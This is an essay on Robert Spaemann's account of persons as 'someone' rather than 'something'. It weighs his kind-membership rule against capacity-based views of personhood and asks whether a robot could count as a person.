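# Robert Spaemann's distinction between "someone" and "something" and whether a robot could be a person

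## What does Spaemann mean by calling a person "someone"?

Robert Spaemann (1927–2018) was a German philosopher who argued that a person, who is "someone", exists in a different way from a lamp or a stone, which is "something". On his account, a being is someone because it belongs to a kind of living being whose typical members have capacities such as reason and self-awareness, even if it lacks those capacities itself. He developed the account to defend infants and severely disabled people. It also bears on whether a robot could be a person, since a robot might show all these capacities without belonging to such a kind. A few ethicists have used his work in that debate.

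Spaemann studied in Münster, Munich and Fribourg, took his doctorate in 1952 under the philosopher Joachim Ritter, and taught at Stuttgart, Heidelberg and Munich until 1992. His parents became Catholics in 1930, and he remained one. Kuciński (2020), in *Robert Spaemann's Ontology of the Persons as a Contribution*, notes that Spaemann tended to resist the label "Christian philosopher" because he did not want readers to suspect that his arguments rested on his faith. Spaemann (1996) set out his account of persons in the eighteen chapters of *Personen*. Oliver O'Donovan's English translation, *Persons: The Difference between "Someone" and "Something"*, followed in 2006. Quotations from the English edition keep O'Donovan's wording, and those from the German are newly translated.

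### The dispute over the word

In the sixth century, the philosopher Boethius defined a person as the individual existence of a rational nature. Spaemann writes that "person" had been a *nomen dignitatis*, a name that carries dignity, ever since, and that from Kant onwards it was the central concept in arguments for human rights. In the years before he wrote the book, its function reversed, as philosophers began to argue that human beings have rights only in so far as they are persons, and that some are not. On this view, small children and people with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia do not count as persons. The view of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Spaemann considered by far the most thorough thinker of this school, also excludes people who are asleep. The Australian ethicist Peter Singer calls the wish to protect all these people simply because they are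 human "speciesism", an immoral partiality towards one's own species.

Noller's encyclopedia entry *Person* separates three historical definitions: Boethius's rational individual, John Locke's being that can conceive itself as itself, and the moral philosophers' "end in itself". Singer and Parfit, as their critics read them, use Locke's definition to decide who counts as an end in itself. Spaemann thought the stakes were so high that he supported the protests, led above all by disabled people, that kept Singer from speaking on German campuses, as his former student Ramelow (2018) recalls in *Teleology and Transcendence*. Spaemann argued that free speech protects attacks on a person's beliefs but not the questioning of that person's very existence.

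Spaemann is more patient in the book. Aristotle held that a man who says one may kill one's mother should be rebuked, not argued with. Spaemann grants that not being easily startled is useful, but he thinks even obvious claims need reasons once somebody disputes them, and that some claims people took to be obvious turn out to have no reasons behind them.

### Neither a sort of thing nor a property

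Spaemann's argument starts from grammar. He claims that "person" is not a sortal term, which is a word that says what a thing is and so lets us pick it out and count it, such as "lamp" or "dog". According to Ramelow, he liked to quote this notion from the philosopher David Wiggins. If we ask what the shape in the hallway is, "a human being" answers the question, as "a lamp" does. "A person" does not, because we must already know whether the shape is a human being or a lamp before we can know whether it is a person.

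People sometimes use "person" just to mean "human being", as when a shape moves in the dark and they say "it's a person". Spaemann recognizes this use. He notes that "We are expecting eight persons for dinner" is a cold way to describe guests, because it only counts them. But saying with emphasis that an individual *is* a person claims a special dignity for her. Spaemann wants to explain how these two uses belong together.

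The word "person" refers to the bearer of properties, not to one of the properties. We call a being a person because of some of the properties it has, but being a person is not another of them. From this Spaemann provisionally concludes that a person is what he is in a different way from the way a lamp is a lamp or a dog is a dog. For this definition to be useful, he has to say what that different way is.

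### Inner distance

Spaemann calls a person "someone" because a person stands at a distance from their own nature. The term is "inner difference" in the German text and "inner distance" in O'Donovan's phrasing. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender calls it the "hallmark of the person" in *Looking for Personality*, his First Things review of the English edition. In his example, a stone that falls from a building is simply an object under the laws of nature. A person who falls knows herself as a falling object, and is both that object and at a distance from it.

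Spaemann approaches the idea through a line from Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. The priest Sarastro ends his aria against revenge by declaring that anyone whom such teachings do not please "does not deserve to be a human being". Taken literally, this should be nonsense. A man can fail to deserve to be a prince because he exists before he gets the title, but there seems to be nobody who exists before being human and could deserve or forfeit it. A dog that stops barking goes on existing, but when it stops being a dog, we say that it no longer exists, not that some lump of matter has given up its doghood. Yet everybody understands Sarastro's line. Spaemann concludes that we think of a human being as standing in some *relation* to being human, while we think of the dog as simply an instance of its kind.

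The aria is weak evidence on its own, since a sceptic will say that "human" there just means "humane" and that the puzzle is a pun. Spaemann partly anticipates this objection, noting that we use "human" as praise and call the worst cruelties "inhuman" although no other animal is capable of them. He takes this usage as further evidence of the same gap, since only a being that can fall short of its own nature in this way would need such a word.

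Spaemann finds stronger support in the pronoun "I". Suppose a man has lost both memory and sight in an accident and asks, "Who am I? Where am I?" Even if he has forgotten that he is a human being, his "I" still refers to exactly one individual, without a sortal term such as "human being". Spaemann adds that this does not make the speaker a pure consciousness. By asking *where* he is, the man assumes that he is a being of some definite sort, at some place in the world, though he doesn't know what sort or what place.

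Spaemann also uses stories of metamorphosis to show how we conceive of personal identity. When an animal dies and rots, only its matter carries on, in the new organisms that the soil feeds. In Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, a man becomes a giant insect but is still the one who said "I". Spaemann observes that only human beings survive a change of species in such tales; the frog who becomes a prince was a prince before. This is unsurprising, since humans tell the stories, but he is interested in what the fictions show about our idea of identity: "Who we are is evidently not simply identical with what we are." He does not think persons can exist apart from their bodies. As First Things reports, he holds that others can identify a person only through one body's continuous existence in space and time, and that "physicality belongs essentially to human personality".

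His best example, which I think depends least on wording, would be familiar to anyone who has tried to quit smoking.

People have desires about their own desires, which the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "second-order volitions." An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. Spaemann points out that the second-order wish is not simply the stronger drive, because it so often loses. A smoker whose fear for his health is too weak to stop him can promise himself a reward for abstaining, treating himself much as he would treat another person he was trying to manipulate. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can feel the longing that the Sirens' song arouses without acting on it. But nobody can choose the basic direction of all his choosing without starting an infinite regress, a problem Spaemann leaves for later in the book.

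Other animals also have a simpler kind of gap. An animal seeks something, such as food or a mate, and can fail to get it. Spaemann thinks human beings are probably alone in being aware of that gap, and so they can take a stance on it. They can expose themselves to pain on purpose, or regret being the way they are.

Spaemann also uses pain as his example for language. He says that "I am in pain" is not a continuation of screaming by other means, because the speaker has to hold back the scream, regard the pain as one event in the world among others, and put it into words under shared rules so that a hearer can understand. Ramelow points out that we scream even if nobody is around, but when we speak, we anticipate somebody's response. Small children often talk about themselves in the third person before they master "I". Spaemann finds this in a way more astonishing than "I" itself, because the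 child is already looking at itself through other people's eyes. Introspection is therefore only one form of inner distance. Inner distance also depends on other people, because language creates it in us and no one invents a language alone.

Spaemann sums up his view by saying that persons *have* their nature, whereas other things simply are theirs. In O'Donovan's English, which Kuciński quotes, "this 'having' is their being". Nusser (2008), in *On the Origin and Foundation of the Concept "The Person"*, objects that Spaemann never properly says who or what has the nature. Nusser follows Thomas Aquinas, for whom it is a rational soul united with this particular body, and he finds Spaemann's formulations cryptic. Spaemann does leave out detail here, but he rules out the worst reading, on which a ghostly owner stands behind the human being. He writes that persons are living beings, and that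 a person remains the same over time through whatever makes a living being of its kind the same.

### A status that nobody confers

Inner distance looks like another capacity, and newborns lack it. If Spaemann required every individual to have it, he would have conceded the argument to Singer. Instead, he uses it to explain why we have the word "person" at all. He then decides who counts as a person by the kind they belong to, a rule that needs its own defence.

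The word "person" adds to a description a status that Spaemann calls "inviolability". He contrasts it with other titles. I can truthfully call a man a king or an officer and still be against kings and officers, but I can't do the same with "person". Anyone who does not want to respect certain human beings as persons must either deny them the title or hold that the whole concept is empty. Whoever calls somebody a person in the full sense already acknowledges obligations towards him. One of these concerns how we compare numbers of people. In the English edition, as First Things quotes it, the value of ten people may exceed that of one, but "ten are no more than one in point of dignity".

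Spaemann says that personhood is the only status that others do not bestow, unlike the rank of a king or an officer, which depends on being crowned or commissioned. He disagrees here with a tradition going back to Fichte and Hegel, in which people become persons through mutual recognition. He keeps much of that tradition, including the thesis that persons exist only in the plural, but he rejects the view that recognition comes before personhood, because a community that creates persons by recognising them could also decline to admit someone. Recognition, in the English wording that Kuciński cites, is "a response to a prior claim", so the person is already entitled to it. A mother, for example, talks to her baby as someone from the start, rather than first training a something until it becomes a someone.

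It is difficult to explain how anyone can tell that the claim is there. Noreikaitė (2025), in *Poetically Man Dwells*, cites passages from the English edition in which Spaemann says that we can observe *what* a being is, but have access to *who* it is only through a free act of recognition. Recognising a person means above all restraining one's own urge to expand and no longer treating the other as a factor in one's own plans. Noreikaitė finds that he does not explain how such an act works, and turns to Kant's aesthetics to fill the gap. Meilaender, in First Things, doubts that anyone can give an entirely compelling reason for recognising others as persons, and does not read Spaemann as sure of one either. This is a weakness in the account, because people are free to withhold recognition from a person or to give it to something that is not one. Spaemann guards against arbitrariness by holding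 that whom we call persons still depends on features we can describe, even though being a person is not itself one of those features.

### Where the word came from

Spaemann thinks we can understand "person" only through the history of the concept, because the word makes a claim and does not merely describe. The Latin *persona*, like the Greek *prosopon*, came from the theatre, where it meant the mask through which an actor's voice sounded. It later came to mean a role in society. Grammarians borrowed it for the first, second and third person, and Roman lawyers used it sometimes for free people as opposed to slaves, and sometimes for all human beings as opposed to things. In these older uses the person was the role, and nature was what lay behind it, whereas today the word refers to the one who plays the role. Spaemann traces the change to Christianity, beginning with the New Testament's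 idea of the "heart", which decides for itself what will rule it. As First Things recounts, the doctrines of God and Christ then gave the idea its name. Theologians described God as three persons in one being, distinguished only by their relations to one another, and Christ as one person with two natures, divine and human. Both doctrines require a "someone" who is not simply identical with a nature. Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, outlines the same history in *Concerning the Notion of Person in Theology* (1990) and calls the concept a product of Christian theology. Spaemann says that without that theology we would have had no name for what we now call persons. He denies that only believers can make sense of the concept, but thinks it conceivable that the concept would eventually disappear if the theology did.

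## Why should belonging to a kind count, and not what the individual can do?

Spaemann and his opponents agree that we would hardly have the word "person" if nobody could reason, speak or say "I". They disagree about the individual who can do none of these things. On the capacity view, she is not a person, but Spaemann holds that she is one if she belongs to a kind whose typical members can do them.

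### The capacity view

Locke defines a person as a being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. Eberl (2017), in *The ontological and moral significance of persons*, points out that Locke dropped the individual substance underneath the thinking, which was part of Boethius's older definition. For Locke, a person exists by exercising a certain activity, whereas for Thomas Aquinas, who adopted Boethius's definition, a person exists by having a rational nature, whether or not she is using it.

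Chappell's *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* (2011) collects the best-known modern versions of Locke's idea. Singer uses "person" for "a rational and self-conscious being". John Harris counts any being that can value its own life as a person. Michael Tooley grants a serious right to life only to an organism that has the concept of a continuing self and believes that it is one. Mary Anne Warren lists six markers: sentience, emotion, reason, the ability to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency.

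Judging by what the individual can do is appealing because it seems to explain why killing a woman is worse than uprooting a tomato plant. "She knows she has a life and wants to go on with it" sounds like a reason, unlike "because she is human", which sounds like a refusal to answer. The same reason would also protect an intelligent visitor from another planet.

But a newborn does not know that she has a life. The bioethicist Tristram Engelhardt accepts that she is therefore not a person, and Chappell quotes him as writing that children "are not persons in a strict sense". By the same criterion, someone with advanced dementia who can no longer think of herself as the same being from one day to the next has stopped being a person, although she is still a living human being.

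Sleepers are a less convincing case. Spaemann reports that Parfit excludes them, but most people who hold the capacity view can easily include them, since a woman who speaks French still knows French while she is asleep. Eberl notes that some of these theorists require only that a person could engage in the relevant activities immediately, with nothing in herself to prevent it. Kuciński, who is sympathetic to Spaemann, concedes that Spaemann sometimes doesn't distinguish enough between his opponents' views, and the sleeper may be an example. A patient who will wake from a coma after three months is harder for capacity theorists to include. She can't engage in those activities immediately, but her brain will let her reason later if all goes well, and the same is true of a newborn.

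Chappell finds it striking that defenders of the view rarely repair criteria that are too demanding. On Tooley's criterion, for example, Hume, Parfit and most Buddhists would have no serious right to life even while awake, because they do not believe in a continuing self.

### The rule and its paradox

In the introduction to his book, Spaemann accepts that we acknowledge a being's claim to be a person because of certain features of its species. But this recognition depends, he writes, "only on belonging to a species whose typical members have these features", so the individual need not have them.

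Spaemann admits that the rule fits awkwardly with the rest of his account. He holds that persons are individuals in a way that dogs and lamps are not, because each person stands at an inner distance from her own nature. Yet under the rule, we judge whether someone is a person only by her species. Spaemann calls this a paradox and accepts it as one of the book's results. He says the rule holds "although or because" persons relate to their species in this unusual way.

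If we counted someone as a person because of her self-awareness, she would matter only for something that others also have, some of them to a greater degree. Spaemann thinks that each member of the community of persons has a place that only that person defines, and that belonging to the species gives them this place without any assessment of their traits. This is a good reason not to *value* people for their traits, but a weaker reason not to require certain traits for personhood, since a university can set an entrance exam and still treat every student it admits as irreplaceable.

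Four individuals show how far the two views differ. Anna is a healthy surgeon. Her son is two days old. Her brother Paul has had a severe cognitive disability since birth and will never speak. The fourth is a monkey whose abilities far exceed those of other monkeys. Arnason, in *The Moral Status of Cognitively Enhanced Monkeys and Other Novel Beings*, considers primates that scientists might modify to develop human-like cognition. Eberl imagines a primate that grows from an embryo with added human neural stem cells and thinks, feels and wills as we do.

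On the capacity view, Anna and the monkey are persons, while her son and Paul are not, though her son will probably become one. On Spaemann's rule, Anna, her son and Paul are all persons, for the same reason and to the same degree. The monkey is not a person if we take the rule literally, because typical monkeys do not reason and its own abilities don't count. Many readers will think the capacity view is wrong about the son and Spaemann's rule is wrong about the monkey. Spaemann's arguments are about the human cases, and hardly any of them would justify denying that the monkey is a person.

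### The arguments of the last chapter

Spaemann defends the rule in a final chapter called "Are All Human Beings Persons?". Hanink (2011), in *Some one, from the start*, counts six arguments in it and uses them to argue against abortion.

Spaemann begins with descent. A chair belongs with other chairs because it is like them, and it could exist even if there had never been another. A living species, in a phrase that First Things quotes, is "a reproductive community first and foremost", and likeness comes second. Human beings are therefore kindred and stand in a personal relation to one another from the outset. Paul did not have to pass a test to become Anna's brother. But dogs are also related by descent, so descent can only make a community of *persons* if human family life is personal through and through. Spaemann says that it is, because he regards the body as the medium in which persons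 realise themselves. So the abilities of typical human beings still explain why the human family is special, and descent determines who belongs to it.

He then returns to the mother, who from the start talks to her baby as someone. Hanink adds Spaemann's observation that the children of deaf-mute parents learn to speak only when people speak to them, and that no audio-visual teaching machine can replace this. Spaemann concludes from such experience that there is "no graduated transition from a 'something' to a 'someone.'"

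Chappell describes the same practice in more detail. A toddler staggers across the room and drops a book on his sister's lap, and his mother says, "How kind of you to let her share your book!" Before she spoke, there may have been no fact about what he was doing. He learns from her to see it as giving. Parents treat a child as someone who reasons and gives before this is literally true, which helps to make it true. Chappell concludes that we look for reason and self-awareness in beings we already take to be persons, and that they are not tests for being a person.

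This is persuasive about parents, but it supports Spaemann less than it seems to. Chappell writes that by interpreting the other as a person "I make him a person", and Spaemann has to reject this because he denies that recognition creates persons. The practice also succeeds only with a child who eventually answers. Paul's mother talked to him too, and he never answered. If she was right to treat him this way, the reason cannot be that it produced speech.

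Defenders of the capacity view often argue that a potential person, like a potential prime minister, does not have the rights of an actual one. Spaemann replies that there are no potential persons: "nothing develops into a person." A backbencher can become prime minister because she is already somebody when she takes office, but there is no earlier somebody who becomes a person. We also talk this way about ourselves. Anna says "I was born in March", not that something was born in March and became her two years later, even though the newborn could not say "I".

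DeGrazia (2008), in *Must We Have Full Moral Status Throughout Our Existence?*, replies to the philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, who also appeals to kind membership. DeGrazia separates the assumption that each of us came into existence at conception from the assumption that we have had full moral status for as long as we have existed. Opponents of abortion usually make both, but he questions the second. An opponent of Spaemann can therefore agree that Anna was once that baby and still doubt that she had all her present rights at the time, just as she was once a child who could not vote. To block this objection, Spaemann needs the further claim that being a person is what Anna fundamentally is, and never a phase of her life. He makes that claim when he writes that persons are *semper in actu*, always actual, and that it is their abilities that develop. Anyone who rejects this will find the argument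 about potential persons circular.

Spaemann's argument about disability starts from how we respond to people like Paul. We regard him as a patient in need of help, not as a healthy creature of another kind. Hanink describes this response as grief over a loss that Paul is suffering now, which makes sense only if he is still the kind of being that ought to be able to speak. *Vernunft und menschliche Natur* illustrates the reasoning behind such judgements with a three-legged lion. Because lions have four legs, we conclude that this lion is injured, not that it isn't really a lion.

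Spaemann even says that severely disabled people give more than they get. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Persons are more than their properties* (2008), he says that friendship and erotic love mostly begin with the other person's qualities. When someone lacks these qualities, we find out whether we can recognise a person without them, and this shows what holds a community of persons together. This is a moving thought, but it cannot be the reason for protecting Paul, because his life would then depend on his usefulness to everyone else's moral education.

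Spaemann also argues that when someone acts with a purpose, we see that a person is there, but when we see no such action, "we cannot reach the same certainty about its absence." Chappell mentions Jean-Dominique Bauby, who wrote *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* after a catastrophic stroke left him able to communicate only by signalling with one eyelid. Had he not found out how to signal, he would have failed any test that required communication, though he would have been the same man. His case is a strong reason for caution with patients who seem unresponsive. It gives less support for counting a newborn as a person, because nobody suspects that Anna's son is reflecting on his life but unable to show it. And if doubt about absence were enough to make someone a person, many animals would be persons too.

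The last argument concerns the kind of respect that persons demand. Hanink asks us to imagine a man who says of his neighbour, "Quite possibly, I ought not to kill her." The remark would baffle a decent listener, because we do not first establish that our neighbours meet a standard and then decide to let them live. If we did, those who already counted as persons would set the standard for everyone else, and could raise it. Spaemann therefore insists on a single criterion that nobody can manipulate, "biological membership of the human race". This is the most practical of his arguments and perhaps the hardest to dismiss, given how often people have drawn the line to exclude others. But it shows only that the rule is safe to live by, and a defender of the capacity view could accept that while still thinking the rule false.

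### Is it speciesism?

Singer would say that Spaemann ranks Paul above the monkey merely because Paul is one of us, much as a racist prefers his own race. Hanink answers that this objection overlooks the moral importance of kinship. The philosopher Eva Kittay, whom Eberl quotes, similarly argues that species membership should be compared to membership in a family, "not racism and not pernicious nationalism".

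The comparison explains why Anna may owe Paul more than she owes a stranger. But their bond doesn't oblige people outside the family, and it doesn't entitle her to treat outsiders as things. Spaemann wants a dignity that everybody must respect, even a visitor from another planet who has no human relatives.

Spaemann has a better answer to the accusation of favouritism, because his rule does not mention human beings. It would cover any species whose typical members had the relevant features, and he says explicitly that the community of persons is not restricted in principle to one species. Eberl quotes the same thought from Patrick Lee and Robert George, who hold that being human is sufficient for full moral worth, but that the criterion is having a rational nature. On this reading, Spaemann favours the human species no more than Singer does. His remark about a single biological criterion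 must then be about which *humans* are persons. The accusation of favouritism fails, but this does not explain why belonging to any kind should count.

### McMahan's objection

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) defends "moral individualism", the view that an individual's moral status depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. He argues against what he calls the "nature-of-the-kind argument", the claim that it is the nature of all human beings to have higher psychological capacities even if some happen to lack them. He concludes that this argument gives us no reason to permit treating animals worse than human beings whose capacities and potential are no higher.

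Suppose that Paul and a dog have equally rich mental lives. Both feel pain and enjoy company, neither makes plans, and no treatment will change this. If it would be wrong to use Paul in a painful experiment but permissible to use the dog, something about Paul himself should explain the difference. The fact that other human beings write novels seems to be about them, and so not a reason to treat Paul differently from the dog.

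*Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* shows how the answer affects the way we should treat people like Paul. On Kittay's view, we must keep them alive, healthy and happy just as we must other people, while McMahan would grant them a status similar to that of animals with comparable abilities.

Spaemann's best available reply is that the kind is not a crowd of other individuals. "Lions have four legs" is not a statistic, and it would remain true even if poachers' traps had maimed most living lions. Likewise, a disease that robbed most human beings of speech would make them ill without changing what is typical of human beings in Spaemann's sense. So to say that Paul belongs to a speaking kind is to say something about Paul himself, namely that he is missing something, which is not true of a dog. This difference already matters morally,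 because we would owe Paul a cure that could give him speech, while nobody wrongs a dog by leaving it speechless.

I think this answers the charge that Paul's status rests on other people's abilities, but it does not fully establish Spaemann's conclusion. It shows that Paul has suffered a misfortune and that we should help him if we can. McMahan can agree and still ask why a misfortune should make someone inviolable. Eberl tries to answer by placing the capacity in the individual rather than the kind. He defines a person as a being whose own nature gives it an active potential for self-conscious thought and free choice, and he has argued that this potential can survive even when the brain tissue needed to exercise it is beyond repair. This would include Paul, and arguably the monkey too. But a potential that nothing could ever realise is hard to distinguish from simply belonging to the kind,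 and McMahan had asked why belonging to the kind should matter.

Chappell gives the appeal to kind some support by questioning its opponents' method. Singer and Harris choose their criterion because it fits moral intuitions we already have, then use it to overturn others, such as the intuition that killing disabled babies is wrong. Chappell asks why this is more than an arbitrary selection of intuitions, though she allows that all system-building in ethics may face the same question. McMahan's conclusion also doesn't force anyone to think less of Paul, since we could satisfy it by treating the dog much better.

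### Can any argument compel recognition?

Hanink finds Spaemann's case "nearly compelling". He also reports a challenge from the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who doubts that any secular argument can ground universal human rights and thinks the usual religious argument fails too. That argument bases human dignity on our resemblance to God in reason and will, which again leaves out people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Wolterstorff instead argues that God's love gives worth to every human being. Hanink is not convinced, because he thinks Spaemann has defended the personhood of people with such disabilities without appealing to God's love.

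Meilaender also accepts that all human beings are persons, but he doubts that any argument can compel someone to recognise them as persons, because he takes the question to be ultimately religious. Whether we open ourselves to others depends, he thinks, on the basic direction of our will. We can experience that openness only as a gift, and people can refuse gifts. On his reading, Spaemann's arguments reassure those who already recognise others as persons that they are not making a mistake.

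Most of the arguments for counting membership of a kind begin with something we do, such as talking to babies or grieving over an illness, and then ask what we must already believe in order to do it. Readers who share the practice learn what it commits them to, but those who are ready to give it up, as Singer sometimes is, can dismiss it as a habit. Meilaender thinks that moral education does more than theory to help us recognise the people around us, and he regards our need for such arguments as a sign that something has already gone wrong.

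## Could a robot belong to a kind of persons?

Spaemann's community of persons is open to other species. If astronauts found a planet whose inhabitants typically reasoned and said "I", all the inhabitants would be persons, including the newborn and the sick.

A robot is a harder case because Spaemann also writes in his introduction that persons are living beings, and in his second chapter that they always belong to some natural kind. He follows Aristotle in holding that life is the being of living things, so a hare is not a body that has life as one feature among others. He thinks that the European tradition of human rights prepared its own destruction when it separated consciousness from life. He does not mention robots there, but a conscious robot, if there could be one, would seem to be a case of consciousness without life.

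### Directedness

Spaemann distinguishes living beings by their directedness, which he calls *Aussein-auf*, roughly "being out for something". A hare can fail because it is after something, unlike a stone rolling downhill. He remarks that the only mistakes in physics are the physicist's. A three-legged hare, like the three-legged lion, is therefore deformed or injured and not just unusual. It fits its surroundings less well, feels worse and will probably die sooner. The hare needs no idea of survival for this to be true. It is aware of food, a mate or a danger, and human observers sum this up as a drive for self-preservation.

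Spaemann mentions machines only briefly in the same passage, where he says that we can speak about animals only by analogy with our own experience or with machines, which are "systems only for us". He does not argue for this description of machines there, but in another essay he adopts Aristotle's view that natural things have a source of movement in themselves, while artificial things depend on the nature of their materials. A car drives because of what its materials naturally do, above all because oil burns. Ramelow draws the same contrast by noting that organisms repair themselves, like a doctor treating himself, and come from others of their kind, while pianos do not make other pianos.

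In *Understanding Sophia?*, the psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs (2022) describes a four-legged robot that the roboticist Josh Bongard and his colleagues built. When it lost a leg, it revised a model of its own body, calculated and tried out new gaits, and walked again on three legs. Outwardly, the robot behaves much like the hare. On Spaemann's premises, however, the hare is worse off for losing its leg, whereas the robot only falls short of what its builders wanted.

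We can now set out the case against robots. Spaemann supplies the first three steps, and the last two are inferences from them.

1. Every person is a living being that belongs to a natural kind.
2. A living being is out for something, and can miss it.
3. A machine is a system only for us.
4. So a machine is not out for anything of its own, and is not a living being.
5. So no machine is a person, however well it reasons or talks about itself, and no series of machines is a kind of persons.

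Spaemann's account of inner distance suggests a reason for step 1, which a critic will say simply defines robots out of the community. He does not apply the account to robots himself. The addict who wants not to want the drug must already want it. A person takes a stance on desires and pains he or she already has, and these come with being alive. A machine that has never sought anything has no impatience to regret, even if it prints "I wish I were less impatient."

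Either way, much depends on step 3. It fits a car better than a system that learns, because the builders of such a system do not choose its behaviour in detail. A defender of robots could say that training gives the system its goals much as natural selection gave the hare its drives. Spaemann can answer that food and danger are present to the hare itself, whatever observers say about its drives. But he would then need to show that nothing is present to the machine, which his remark takes for granted. He also cannot say that a robot consists of purposeless stuff, because, according to Ramelow, he finds a form of directedness even in non-living things, since atoms and molecules have inclinations of their own. He must therefore mean that the robot lacks a purpose that belongs to the whole machine.

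### The rule without the requirement of life

The strongest case for robots keeps Spaemann's kind-membership rule but drops his requirement of life. Suppose a company builds ten thousand household robots called Veras. Nearly all of them reason, keep their promises and sometimes wish they had a better temper, but one has a fault and never speaks. The silent Vera is not a person on the capacity view, but she is on the amended rule, for the same reason as Anna's brother Paul, who will never speak either. Anyone who finds Spaemann convincing about Paul may wonder why it should matter that Vera isn't alive.

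The word "kind" causes a problem here, because Spaemann groups chairs by likeness but living beings by descent. Paul belongs to a speaking kind by descent, even though he does not speak. If the Veras form a kind because they all reason and speak, then the silent one does not belong to it, and the rule becomes the capacity view. The defender of robots needs something other than shared capacities to make the silent Vera a member, as descent does for Paul.

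The obvious candidate for a robot's kind is its model series, but the company decides where a series begins and ends. The silent Vera came off the same production line as the others, so it could count as a Vera, just as a clock that has never ticked is still a clock. But the company could sell its faulty robots under another name, or ship so many Veras with self-reflection switched off that the typical Vera no longer has any. Membership in a model series therefore fails to meet Spaemann's requirement for a criterion that nobody could manipulate.

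A kind might instead be an architecture, meaning the general design of the software. This definition is harder to manipulate but much too broad. Engineers use the same type of neural network for chatbots and for predicting the shapes of proteins, and a protein predictor can no more describe itself than a pocket calculator can. A network also has its architecture before anybody trains it, when it can't yet do anything useful. An untrained network differs from a human newborn, who is already developing toward speech, although she needs other people to get there. The network could become a chatbot or a protein predictor, depending on the data engineers train it on.

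Exact copies of one program would form a kind with clear boundaries. They would also have the same abilities, so the rule would make a difference only when a copy was damaged. If the company runs the program on a thousand machines, it is unclear whether there are a thousand Veras or one Vera in a thousand places. Spaemann counts persons by counting living bodies, and he gives each person a place that nobody else can fill. A program that its owners can pause, duplicate and restore from a backup does not obviously have such a place.

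Even if the defender settles on the model series as the robot's kind, it isn't clear that the silent Vera inherits anything from the others. The best argument for Paul was that he is missing something, and that this is a misfortune for *him*. The silent Vera fails to meet a specification, which gives her owner a reason to complain. Her silence is a misfortune for her only if things can go well or badly for her, and that is the directedness that the defender gave up along with life. One could reply that she was meant to have a life like the other Veras, but that was her designers' intention.

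The rule gives even stranger results for a single prototype. If the company has built only one Vera, and she reasons and speaks, she is the typical member of her kind because there is no other, so belonging to that kind adds nothing to her own abilities. If the company then builds fifty duller Veras, she stops being typical and, absurdly, stops being a person. The last surviving human being would not face this problem, because she would still belong to a species with a long history.

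### Three wordings of the rule

Even the wording of the rule matters when the exceptional individual is a machine. Suppose that in a series of a thousand cleaning robots, none of which has ever shown a sign of self-awareness, one begins to reason about its own life. We can leave aside for now whether a person has to be alive.

In his introduction, Spaemann asks what "typical" members of the kind can do. Typical cleaning robots can't reason about their lives, so the exceptional one is not a person, just as the gifted monkey is not.

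In Gunkel and Wales's *Debate*, an exchange about personhood and AI, the theologian Jordan Wales credits Spaemann with a slightly different version, in which a person is a member of a kind "the mature members of which ordinarily have these capacities". The word "ordinarily" again excludes the exceptional robot, unless it is exceptional only in age. If every robot in the series would become self-aware after eight years of running, and only this one has run that long, then it is the first adult of its kind and the other 999 are already persons, as children are. Wales doubts that artefacts can be conscious and does not apply his wording this way. Anybody who did would have to explain what growing up means for a robot, and whether a software update counts as growing up.

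Meilaender's version in First Things is the most generous. He writes that if there are other species of living beings who "at least sometimes" show the characteristics of personal life, we would have to recognise all their members as persons. He is speaking only of living beings, but if we extend his wording to machines, one self-aware cleaning robot could make all thousand robots persons, just as one gifted monkey could make all monkeys persons. He may instead mean that the members of such a species show these characteristics at some times and not at others, as we do when we wake and sleep. On that reading, one exceptional robot would not be enough.

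Most people would probably say that the self-aware robot is a person and the other 999 are not, but none of the three wordings implies this. We could reach that result only by judging the robot by its own abilities, which is the capacity view, or by declaring it a kind of its own, which is equivalent.

### Does a person have to be alive?

Spaemann's account therefore needs the requirement of life, because descent determines who belongs to a kind and directedness explains why a defect is a misfortune for the one who has it. But the requirement could still be false. To defend it, a follower of Spaemann has to show that nothing lifeless could have the inner life of a person.

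Fuchs argues for this. He describes understanding another person as "understanding not something, but someone", which sounds like Spaemann, and he wrote a chapter on Spaemann's ontology in a 2024 collection. But he does not cite Spaemann in this article and builds instead on the philosopher Hans Jonas, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio.

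Fuchs argues that a living body has to keep itself in a precarious balance by exchanging matter with its surroundings. When the balance slips, the animal must register this and act, or it dies. Higher animals register it by feeling hunger, thirst, pain or satisfaction. He thinks that this feeling of being alive comes first, and that all thinking rests on it. An organism also makes its own parts, while engineers make a robot's parts and then assemble them. A robot has no metabolism and only needs to recharge its batteries occasionally. Nothing is at stake for it because it can't die, even if it breaks, and so it has nothing to feel.

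He does not think a model of itself would help the robot. The robot would already need some self-awareness to recognise the model as a model of *itself*, and a further model could not supply that self-awareness without starting a regress.

Fuchs adds that we take other people's consciousness for granted, rather than inferring it from their behaviour, because we share with them a form of life that includes birth, growth, hunger, sleep and death. He calls this sharing "conviviality". In 2022 he wrote that AI systems failed at questions such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, but this does not undermine his argument, since he allowed that a machine might one day pass any test of conversation and denied that passing would make it conscious.

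The argument from conviviality explains why we never doubt that our neighbours have minds. It gives less reason to deny that an unfamiliar being has one, and Fuchs extends it to other species whose expressions of feeling resemble ours. The argument from metabolism is more fundamental, but it rests on an inference from how feeling arises in animals to what feeling requires anywhere. Fuchs mentions a proposal by Damasio and Kingson Man to build robots from soft, sensor-filled tissues that would have to keep their own internal state in balance. Such a robot would have something like a concern for itself, but Man and Damasio doubt whether it would feel anything. Fuchs leaves open whether feeling needs the chemistry of cells.

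Spaemann's account does not seem to require a person to be made of carbon compounds, as every known living thing is. He names no particular material in his account of directedness, and a silicon creature that fed itself, healed and could fare badly would seem to meet his description of a living being. Chemistry explains much of why known life is carbon-based. Carbon forms long chains and rings, while silicon in a watery environment tends to end up as silica, the main ingredient of sand. Carbon can therefore support a metabolism more easily, but it is not enough for life, since a robot made of rubber would contain carbon and still not be alive.

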